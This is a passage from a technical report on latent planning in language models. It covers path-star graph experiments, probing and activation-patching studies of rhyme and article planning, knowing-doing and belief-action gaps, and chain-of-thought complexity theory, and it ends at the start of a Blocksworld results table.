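Bachmann and Nagarajan rule out recovering a plan from such a model, but a wrapper can still find the right answer by checking the model's guesses. Suppose a model picks among five arms at random, and a wrapper draws ten independent answers and keeps one that ends at the goal. All ten are wrong with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so benchmark accuracy would rise from 20% to about 89%, even though the model still picks at random.

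This works because there are so few options. If the route has three five-way choices in a row and the wrapper can check only the end, a random route is right once in 125. Ten tries then succeed with probability

1 − (124/125)^10 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. Checking after every choice would bring the cost down to about 15 guesses on average, five for each choice. But every step along a wrong arm follows a real link, so a program that tests only whether steps are legal would accept the arm all the way to its last node. To reject it at the first node, the checker would have to do the lookahead itself.

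Repeated tries also help only if they differ. An overconfident model might give 96% probability to one of the five arms, chosen without regard to the goal, and 1% to each of the others. It would be right 20% of the time on a single try, but only about 28% of the time with ten tries, because it would mostly repeat the same arm. Models that have memorised their training answers could easily behave like this, and an accuracy near 1/d does not distinguish them from models that spread their guesses evenly. A wrapper that rules out each rejected arm would need at most five tries with either kind of model.

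Because the trained models follow arms so well, a more efficient wrapper could supply each possible first node in turn, let the model write the rest of the arm, and keep the arm that ends at the goal. At the accuracies in the table, this would solve nearly every graph with up to ten arms, though the wrapper, not the model, would choose the arm.

A wrapper's gain is evidence of a hidden plan only if it exceeds what the same wrapper would add to blind guesses, with the same number of tries and the same check. On the route with three choices, a model that gets each choice right 60% of the time succeeds 22% of the time with one try and 91% of the time with ten independent tries. That rise is similar to the one from 20% to 89% on the single choice, but ten blind guesses at this route would succeed only 8% of the time, so most of the improvement depends on what the model knows.

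The fair baseline for the path-star models is a guesser that follows links correctly but picks an arm at random, without information about which one leads to the goal. A program that wrote random labels would almost never produce a connected path, so comparing the models with it would make them look like good planners. Majority voting has no outside check, so it would leave the link-following guesser at 20% on a single five-way choice.

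### Was next-token prediction to blame?

Ordinary left-to-right models can learn the path-star task under other training conditions. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, agrees that the shortcut uses up most of the training signal, but argues that the models mainly lack practice on easier parts of the problem. Suppose the goal in the example above is sometimes 71 instead of 29. The model then needs only one backward lookup to find the 5, and once it has learned that lookup, it can repeat it when the goal is 29.

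Choosing goals at random along the arm made the task learnable on small graphs, even though the shortcut was still available. Mixing arms of different lengths, hiding some of the supplied nodes, and training the model to rank upcoming nodes in order also worked. All these methods worked less well as the graphs grew, and Frydenlund tested no more than five arms and 15 nodes per path. The conditions were also easier than in the original experiments because the model saw new graphs throughout training and there were fewer possible labels. Under conditions closer to the original ones, random goals worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

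Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, models had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs before answering. This requires no choice between arms, yet the models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could find the first nodes and sort them, but they could not match each one to the end of its arm. On this account, the hard part is tracing an arm internally. A wrapper would still have to supply the same help, because a model that can't trace an arm can't tell which first node is right.

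More data helps if the model is trained to predict more than the path. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained ordinary Transformers to predict the graph's description as well as the path. With up to 50 million different graphs, 250 times as many as in the original experiments, the models learned most graph shapes almost perfectly. Models trained to predict only the path failed even with the same amount of data.

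*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis because it kept the original 200,000 examples and 100 labels. Its method adds a second objective to next-token prediction. A small extra network predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the next token, then repeats this for several steps. This pushes the model to store information about later nodes before it writes the first one. Accuracy was close to 100% on all three shapes tested, the largest with seven arms and seven nodes per path. The finished model still wrote from left to right as usual, so the improvement came from training.

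Teoh and colleagues found a similar benefit on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. A model trained on next-token prediction solved 33% of new problems, compared with 55% to 59% for theirs. Most of the calculation errors were in the last equation. The models had apparently already made the target impossible to reach, and then wrote a false equation that gave the target anyway. As on the path-star task, the visible error came after the decision that caused it.

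Training models to predict several tokens ahead has had mixed results. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that it succeeds on star graphs where next-token prediction fails. On a tree task without the Clever Hans shortcut, the paper reports that models trained on next-token prediction begin to learn planning, but those trained on multi-token prediction still do better. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on a graph with five arms and paths of length five, while training the model to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy.

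It is unclear how far the problem extends beyond such puzzles. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to resolve a plot from the events before it without learning to set up the resolution in advance, but they did not test this. Frydenlund thinks the failure is unlikely to be nearly as severe in complex tasks, because a small change makes the path-star task learnable.

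### Writing the path in another order

A diffusion language model starts with every position blank and fills in the blanks over several rounds, in any order. Trainin and colleagues found that their diffusion model filled in the path from the goal back to the start, so each node needed only one lookup. It learned from far fewer examples than the left-to-right model, but this advantage disappeared when both had to predict only the first node. They conclude that the diffusion model had learned to avoid lookahead rather than to do it better.

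The order in which the diffusion model fills the blanks is set at inference, and it can determine whether the model produces the solution it has learned. On paths of 20 nodes, the model was nearly perfect when it filled in one node at a time, but got only 36% of nodes right when it filled in eight at once. This choice isn't available with an ordinary path-star model, because it has trained only on paths written forwards.

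Diffusion training does not always find the backward solution. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, trained the same diffusion model eight times on graphs with five arms. Some runs became nearly perfect, while others stalled. In one failed run, the model guessed the node next to the start before working out the others, much as a left-to-right model would.

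Standard diffusion models also have trouble when the arms vary in length. Insertion models, which can add a token anywhere in a growing text, were almost perfect with both fixed-length and variable-length arms in *A Continuous-Time Markov Chain Framework for Insertion Language Models* (2026).

### How far ahead larger models can look

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked much larger models for the first node alone, with no written reasoning. They trained each model on arms of a single length so that it could not build up from easier cases. A small Transformer trained from scratch could learn arms with up to three nodes after the start, which is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results because their shortest arms had four. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five after further training. GPT-5.4, given worked examples in its prompt but no further training, did better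 than chance on arms of up to seven nodes.

These limits apply only to what a model works out before it writes anything. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write the backward trace first, the models learned to handle 20 steps within 20 training updates.

Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes stayed at chance accuracy, but some models trained on shorter arms could solve arms of those lengths. A model can therefore lack a plan because of its training examples, even when its architecture could represent that plan.

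On arms longer than those they had trained on, several models scored well below chance. These models often named a node on the correct arm that was too far from the start, like answering 71 instead of 5 in the example above. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model seems to have started tracing back from the goal and stopped too early. Scoring only the exact first node puts it below chance, but scoring its choice of arm would show that it had part of the solution. A wrapper could finish the trace from the node the model named, although the same lookups would also work from the goal.

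## Evidence that a model holds a plan it does not carry out

On the path-star task, a model that lacks a plan has chance-level accuracy on the one step that matters. It is harder to show that a model has a plan but fails to carry it out. The model must contain information about the right continuation and be able to use it, yet still produce the wrong output. A rise in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is not sufficient evidence of this, because lucky guesses also raise it.

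The most direct test is to strengthen the information already inside the model and see whether the mistake goes away. Researchers have done this for single words, but for decisions in games and simulated tasks they have mostly used a weaker method, asking the model separate questions about a situation in which it acts badly.

### Why decoding a future word is not enough

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from these activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a probe's ability to predict a word ten tokens before the model writes it does not show that the model planned the word. If a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict later numbers even though the model planned nothing. Probes also sometimes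 pick up information that the model never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen use short stories to show the problem. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked them to add a sentence introducing a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the output switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one. The swap covered only one token, so information elsewhere in the prompt may have preserved the original animal. But the sentences also showed little sign of preparing for a particular animal. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives fit many other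 animals.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for what they call latent planning, meaning planning that a model does not write out. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later, with at least one other token in between. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word. Take the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would meet the first condition but not the second, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model has only recalled the answer early. Backward planning is the condition that matters for a task like Blocksworld, where the first action has to suit a later one.

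### Planning one word ahead

The simplest tests use a short word whose form depends on the word after it. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to select "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". In a second task, all but one of five dogs leave, so the model has to write "there is 1" rather than "there are". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without written reasoning.

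All the models did well when the right article was "a", which is more common. The two smallest never wrote "an", the 4-billion and 8-billion models wrote it some of the time when they should have, and only the 14-billion model did so in more than 80% of those cases. On the counting task, the models below 8 billion parameters mostly failed when the right verb was "is", while the larger ones made no errors.

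The small models could do the subtraction. Every model gave the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb. After the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog", while the larger models tended to change the number to fit the verb. On the article task, the larger models usually named the expected word once they had the right article, but this is weaker evidence because the article hints at the word.

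A model that can give the number after the verb may not have had it before the verb. To check, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model chose the article, and these activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the "accountant" features in cases the model had got right made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Amplifying random features did not help.

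This comes close to directly demonstrating an unexecuted plan, since the features were already active and only needed to be stronger. However, Hanna and Ameisen used the intended word to pick which features to amplify, so a wrapper that did not know the answer could not use the same method. The mid-sized models also had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded, which suggests that the plan was partly missing as well as too weak to affect the article.

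A feature for "accountant" might also promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the planning features while holding all the others fixed. This did harm about as often as it helped, so most of the benefit must pass through intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but it is hard to believe that it treats "is 1" the same way.

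The ability varies by task. On a Spanish version of the task, no model chose the feminine article "la" in more than 60% of the cases that called for it, and amplifying features did little because few planning features were active. In Chinese, a noun determines which measure word comes before it. Swapping the planning features between ten example sentences produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task. They suggest that teacher forcing is one reason, since training supplies the correct "an" even when the model would not have chosen it. The model can then learn to predict "accountant" without planning the word in advance, much as the path-star models learned to follow an arm without learning to choose one.

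### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets test planning over a whole line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues found an internal feature for "rabbit". Changing that feature altered both the final word and the words before it, so this case meets both conditions.

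The Qwen-3 models gave much weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a planned ending. Later in the line, features that mark an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

To test for forward planning, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different one. The two largest models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second lines written under this intervention and compared them with the original second lines. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, the altered lines should have been easier to end on it, but the success rate was about the same for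 both. The wording had changed, but not in a way that clearly led up to the new ending.

There were hints of planning over shorter distances. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". Amplifying such features in ordinary stories produced phrases like "had a recurring dream". However, only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the chosen word, made sense and had wording adapted to that word.

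In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where a model stores the coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted words at that distance in ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break also did clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line.

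To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui applied activation patching. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", copied activations from the second run into the first at one position, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". They used five such pairs of prompts. Copying the activations from every layer at the line break changed the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but no more than 7% of the time in any of the other 13 models. In the larger of those models, copying at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. These models seem to use that word when generating the rhyme, even though a probe can also find the rhyme at the line break.

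In Gemma-3-27B, the information moved to the line break around the middle of the network. Replacing everything there at the best single layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). Replacing only the part carried by five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, changed it 57% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui leave open whether the model normally uses this information or responds to it only when someone inserts it. Their test counted rhymes, so it supports forward planning but does not show whether the rest of the line prepares for the ending.

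Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore the only model here that shows good evidence of planning backwards over a line. The Qwen models show little sign of an early plan for the line that a wrapper could recover, and they seem to compute the rhyme only when it is needed.

### Hidden signs that an answer is right

A model might also have information about whether its work is correct and fail to use it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in open reasoning models, which often reach an answer, recheck it and try again. They split each chain of thought into segments at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each intermediate answer as right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of each segment.

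For an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on the MATH benchmark, the probe's AUC was 0.84, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Its 79% accuracy is less impressive, since about 77% of the intermediate answers were right anyway. The probe had some success well before the answer appeared. A tenth of the way into a stretch of reasoning, its accuracy was 14 points below its peak. This early signal may partly reflect how easy the problem is, rather than any check of the answer.

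Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model but has no training in long reasoning. The probe did much worse on this model, even when they compared only final answers. They suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens a model's internal signal of whether an answer is right. The comparison covers one pair of models on one benchmark, so it only weakly supports a general difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

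They then used the probe to decide when the reasoning model should stop. Stopping at the first answer that scored above 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and did not change accuracy. The model had often kept checking an answer when its activations already indicated that the answer was right.

The model had information it wasn't using, but using it made the model faster without solving any more problems. The probe also learned from labelled answers, so part of its skill came from outside the model. A probe trained on the school maths problems in GSM8K had an AUC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles. Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only that a model can recognise a good answer, not that it has a plan for reaching one.

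### The knowing-doing gap

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues measured what they call the knowing-doing gap, in which a model can describe the right action but takes another. They used bandit problems, in which a player has 50 presses to divide among several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around an unknown average, so the player has to balance pressing buttons that have given high rewards against trying others that might be better.

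A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button a score and always picks the highest. In the version that the model in this experiment wrote out, the score is

average reward + √(2 × ln(t) / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is larger for buttons with few presses, and a button that nobody has pressed gets an infinite score.

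In 64 games, Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to write down the algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose a button. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest was the one that really had the highest score, which happened 87% of the time. In those cases, it picked that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the greedy choice, the best button among those it had already tried.

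Under these definitions, a greedy choice counts as an error only while some button is untried, because once the player has tried them all, the best tried button is the best overall. Most of the gap therefore comes from failing to try new buttons, rather than from a general inability to act on a calculation.

The example that Schmied and colleagues print also makes the line between knowing and doing less clear, because the mistake was already in the last step of the model's written reasoning. The model gave the untried buttons infinite scores, then wrote that green had the highest score, at about 1.47, and pressed green. Their grading did not count this mistake because it covered only the calculated numbers.

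Gemma2 27B performed almost as well as UCB when a simple rule made it try every button once before choosing freely. The model could evidently use the results once it had them. But the rule made the decision that the model kept getting wrong, so the improvement came partly from outside the model. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to larger models, but did not test them.

### The belief-action gap

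In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a model believes about its situation from how it chooses its actions. They had the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. It made 3,194 moves over 200 runs. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model believed it was and whether it believed it had the key, and a second method to infer from its moves how much it valued each position.

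The belief-action gap is the value that the model gives up by its choice, judged by its own estimated beliefs and values:

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

If moving right is worth 1.2 on average under those beliefs and moving up is worth 0.7, a model that moves up has a gap of 0.5. Across all moves, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probes' estimate of the model's situation became less certain during reasoning, so a more certain estimate of the grid does not explain the smaller gap.

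These figures depend on how well the inferred values describe the model. With four possible moves, a random guess is right 25% of the time. The inferred values predicted 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two stages, so part of the change in the gap could come from the fitting.

Okcu and colleagues found clearer evidence by questioning the model directly. In three examples, the model walked into a wall but correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. They also interrupted the reasoning at many points to ask for the model's preferred move and for facts about its surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any reported fact was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, every report about the current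 state was correct throughout.

Okcu and colleagues edited the model's reasoning to see what controlled its choice of move. When they gave it reasoning written for a different decision, it mostly preferred the move that went with that reasoning. Adding one sentence that endorsed its second-choice move switched its preference every time it had been less than 70% confident, and 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% confident. Editing activations had much less effect. Steering them towards a chosen move worked 3.6% of the time, no better than a random edit, and replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens worked at most 20.8% of the time. They say only that these particular edits gave little control, and do not conclude that the model ignores the information.

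Written reasoning thus strongly affects what this model does, but the added sentence worked whether or not the move was good. If a wrapper adds text and the answer improves, the text may have supplied the better answer rather than elicited one the model already had.

### Reading a situation correctly and choosing badly

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), by Li, Krishnan and Padman, is the largest behavioural study. It compares 17 fast systems, which choose from a list of possible actions without writing any reasoning, with the reasoning model GPT-6.1. Each system had to choose the next action in 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service and other settings. It also had to answer separate questions about facts such as what it was carrying or whether its last action had worked.

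For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came in situations where every reported fact was right. These high shares are weaker evidence of a gap than they appear, because the systems read nearly everything correctly. The fast system JEV got all the facts right in 83% of situations. If misreading had no effect on its actions, about 83% of its wrong actions would fall in those situations, but 73% did. Misreading did matter, since JEV chose wrongly 21% of the time when all its facts were right and 38% when at least one was wrong.

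An exact search of three of the simulators showed that between 5% and 42% of the actions counted as a system's errors were as good as the listed answer. Among the errors GPT-6.1 made after reading correctly, the share was 34% in one simulator and 96% in another.

On natural situations, the factual questions may also leave out something that the decision needs. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 situations in which the answers fully determine the action. Each has a history that establishes eight facts and an ordered list of four rules, and the system must apply the first rule whose condition holds. The table gives the percentage of correct actions for four systems:

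| System | Facts only | History only | History plus the system's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 100 | 79.1 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.4 | 79.7 | 95.5 |
| SimpleJev-27B | 100 | 55.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-6.1 | 100 | 92.8 | 93.1 |

JEV could read the facts from the history and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. In about half its errors, it applied a later rule whose condition also held, and in most of the rest it acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned. Giving JEV its own earlier answers about the facts removed most of these errors. Adding correct but irrelevant facts made it slightly worse, so the benefit did not come just from having more text. The improvement is good evidence of elicitation because the helpful facts came from JEV itself, although the researchers chose the questions. Accuracy reached 99.6% when a program applied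 the rules to JEV's answers, but the program was doing the part that had caused JEV difficulty.

Not every model fails this way. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99% of the time from the history alone. GPT-6.1 had misread at least one relevant fact in 60 of its 86 errors, and its own answers did not help because they repeated the misreadings.

On natural situations, a system's own answers usually added only two to five percentage points. Li and colleagues looked for the reason in 644 situations from ALFWorld, where an agent might have to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. These situations come closest to requiring a plan with several stages. JEV chose the right action 71.6% of the time. Giving it correct facts relevant to the decision added about 5 points, while naming the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance, added 16. Correct facts and the correct sub-goal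 together added 21, but JEV's own versions of both added only 6.

In 41% of JEV's 183 errors, the model got every fact right but the sub-goal wrong when asked, which suggests that it lacked the next stage of the plan. In another 37%, it got both the facts and the sub-goal right but still chose the wrong action, so these errors are better candidates for an unexecuted plan.

Even this division is uncertain. GPT-6.1 named the listed sub-goal only 35% of the time but chose the right action 95% of the time, so a model that gets the sub-goal wrong may still have a plan. Li and colleagues add that a model that answers a factual question correctly may not have used that fact when it acted. They tested single decisions from fixed histories, so naming the right next stage does not show that a model could have produced the whole plan.

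## Step-by-step reasoning

Several of the models above chose better actions when the prompt plainly stated the relevant facts. A chain of thought lets a model write out those facts itself.

### Worked examples and a single sentence

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) began the prompt with a few solved problems, writing out the reasoning in each solution. The model then wrote out its own reasoning before answering the new problem. They called this chain-of-thought prompting and wrote in their paper's title that it "elicits reasoning". Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues got some of the same improvement in accuracy without any examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

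A worked example shows the model how to solve a kind of problem, so a better answer may be due to the method its writer supplied. Kojima's sentence gives the model no method. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested both on GPT-4-Turbo. In one task, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. GPT-4-Turbo was right 56% of the time when asked directly, barely better than guessing. It was right 96% of the time with Kojima's sentence and 99% with worked examples. Even with worked examples whose reasoning was wrong, it was right 97% of the time.

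The content of the examples hardly mattered, so GPT-4-Turbo must already have been able to track a coin and only had to write the flips down. The results were similar for joining the last letters of a list of words. The model scored 10% when answering directly, 53% with the sentence, 51% with correct examples and 48% with incorrect ones. Both are good cases of elicitation, but the tasks are very easy.

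### A plan with and without the states

In the Blocksworld problem from the start of this report, C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is A on B on C. A direct answer contains only the moves in the left column. A chain of thought can add the right column, one line after each move.

| Move | State after the move |
|---|---|
| (start) | C on A; A and B on the table; hand empty |
| Unstack C from A | Hand holds C; A and B on the table, both clear |
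| Put C down | A, B and C on the table, all clear; hand empty |
| Pick up B | Hand holds B; A and C on the table, both clear |
| Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| Pick up A | Hand holds A; B on C; B clear |
| Stack A on B | A on B on C; hand empty |

Before the fifth move, the model has to establish that the hand is empty and that nothing sits on A. It can read both facts from the line above if the right column is included, but otherwise it has to work them out from the starting state and the first four moves, and do so again at every later move.

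The right column does not show which move to make. After the second move, the model could pick up A, stack it on B and record the result accurately, but the plan would include a detour. To avoid this, the chain would have to start from the goal: C at the bottom, then B, then A. If the model writes this order down before the first move, each line needs only one lookup, as when it writes a path-star route backwards.

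### Why written steps can help

Besides storing the state, written steps give the network more serial computation, meaning operations that each depend on the result of the one before. They can also steer the model towards solutions it has learned, since a text that opens with careful working resembles training texts that go on to solve the problem correctly.

Serial computation is the only one of these with a developed theory. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token it writes adds another pass through them. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as increasing the network's effective depth in proportion to the length of the chain.

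Their proofs rely on circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits with constant depth and polynomially many gates, some of which can take a majority vote of their inputs. NC1 circuits use only simple two-input gates, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Researchers widely believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0, and Feng and colleagues assume this.

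Under that assumption, for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, there is a length of arithmetic expression at which no such transformer gets every answer right immediately after reading the problem. The theorem covers arithmetic modulo a prime, in networks that store each number with about log n bits for an input of length n. Feng and colleagues prove the same result for systems of linear equations.

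When a transformer writes out its steps, five layers are enough for the arithmetic, and its width does not have to grow as the expression gets longer. At each step, it simplifies one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Four layers are enough for the equations. This half of the result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how the length of the chain matters. Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before its answer. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors,

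TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The left side holds because a transformer can simulate one step of the machine with each token. If t can be any polynomial, both sides come to the same thing, so these transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time.

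| Length of the chain | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n tokens | Only problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n tokens | Everything a finite automaton can do, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Polynomially many tokens | Exactly P |

The limits hold for transformers in general, but the constructions assume an idealised kind of attention, a mask that hides the current token from itself, and a slightly generalised normalisation step. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a tighter limit for logarithmic chains, which stay inside TC0 with the usual softmax attention. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result for finite-precision networks, where a chain of thought again lets constant-depth networks solve serial problems.

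A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state after each symbol it reads. For example, one can track five different objects hidden under five cups as it reads a list of swaps, such as cup 1 with cup 4, then cup 4 with cup 2. Each swap specifies positions rather than objects, so which objects it moves depends on the earlier swaps. Even with only five cups, finding the final arrangement is as hard as any problem in NC1. A transformer without a chain of thought can't do this for arbitrarily long lists unless TC0 equals NC1, but one that writes down the arrangement after every swap can.

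Tracking blocks is easier because every Blocksworld move names the block and where it goes, so the last move that involved a block gives its position. A fixed number of layers can look that up, so the depth limit does not explain why a model loses track of its blocks. The limit could matter for choosing the first action. Even in a direct answer, the model gets some extra computation for later actions because each action it writes adds tokens, but it gets none for the first.

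Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no chain of thought of polynomial length is enough for every case. Finding a plan without minimizing its length is easy, because a model can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up.

These theorems concern what a transformer can do with some setting of its weights. They do not show that training will find that setting, or at what length a real model with dozens of layers has to fail. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic, equations and two standard algorithm problems. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on step-by-step solutions learned the tasks and could handle somewhat longer inputs than those they were trained on. Because the step-by-step solutions were in the training data, this shows that written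 steps make a procedure learnable, but not that a prompt can elicit one.

### Complexity results of 2026

AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in the last months of 2026, so the assumptions behind these theorems need checking. None of the results described in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) or in three blog posts by Scott Aaronson that autumn decides whether TC0 equals NC1. A proof that they differ would make the impossibility theorems unconditional. If they were proved equal, the theorems would no longer rule out direct answers, but the constructions that use written steps would still hold.

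*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists the most closely related result, L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to a computer with logarithmic memory. Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusions about short chains assume that logarithmic memory is not enough to solve every problem in P, or to find whether one point in a directed network leads to another. L = BPL settles neither question. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Neither result affects any assumption used here.

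Merrill and Sabharwal show that chains of linear length are too short to recognise every context-free language, a class that includes the nested syntax of most programming languages, unless some algorithm can do so in roughly n² time. The best algorithm they cite takes about n^ω steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. OpenAI has now proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. This lowers the time from about n^2.37 to about n^2.25. Faster matrix multiplication can't reduce it to n², but another method might.

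*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues of limits on multi-layer transformers. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture, such as the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Its bound depends on the number of attention heads, the size of each head and the numerical precision.

### Which gains count as elicitation

Writing down the state is elicitation if the model already makes the right move whenever it is given a correct state, because the written state then only prevents an execution failure. Steering is also elicitation, because the model had already learned the better solution and the prompt made it more likely to appear.

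Serial computation is a mixed case because the chain of thought elicits operations the model has learned but may combine them into a new plan. A prompt that demonstrates a strategy also adds information from its author, unless the model had already learned the strategy.

Experiments rarely separate these effects. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split a model's reasoning on maths problems into steps. They had the model finish the solution 50 times from each step to estimate its chance of reaching the right answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with an optional thinking mode, this chance was above one half at every step in 24% of responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on.

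Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", which would favour steering. Their measurement does not show this, because they make their first-step estimate by letting the model write all the remaining reasoning. A high estimate means that the model reliably reaches the answer, which it might do by recalling a solution or by computing one over hundreds of steps. They also left out thinking-mode responses of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total. If those responses were to harder problems, 61% is too high.

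A single step can still matter a great deal. In one geometry problem, a step that uncovered a sign error raised the chance of a correct answer from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step with nearly the same wording had no effect, so reading a chain of thought is a poor way to tell which steps influenced the answer.

### Blocksworld prompts in 2024

Stechly and colleagues ran a careful early test of chain-of-thought prompting on planning. In their main comparison, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack of 3 to 20 blocks. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The worked examples showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks. The table gives the percentage of 261 problems that each model solved.

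| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
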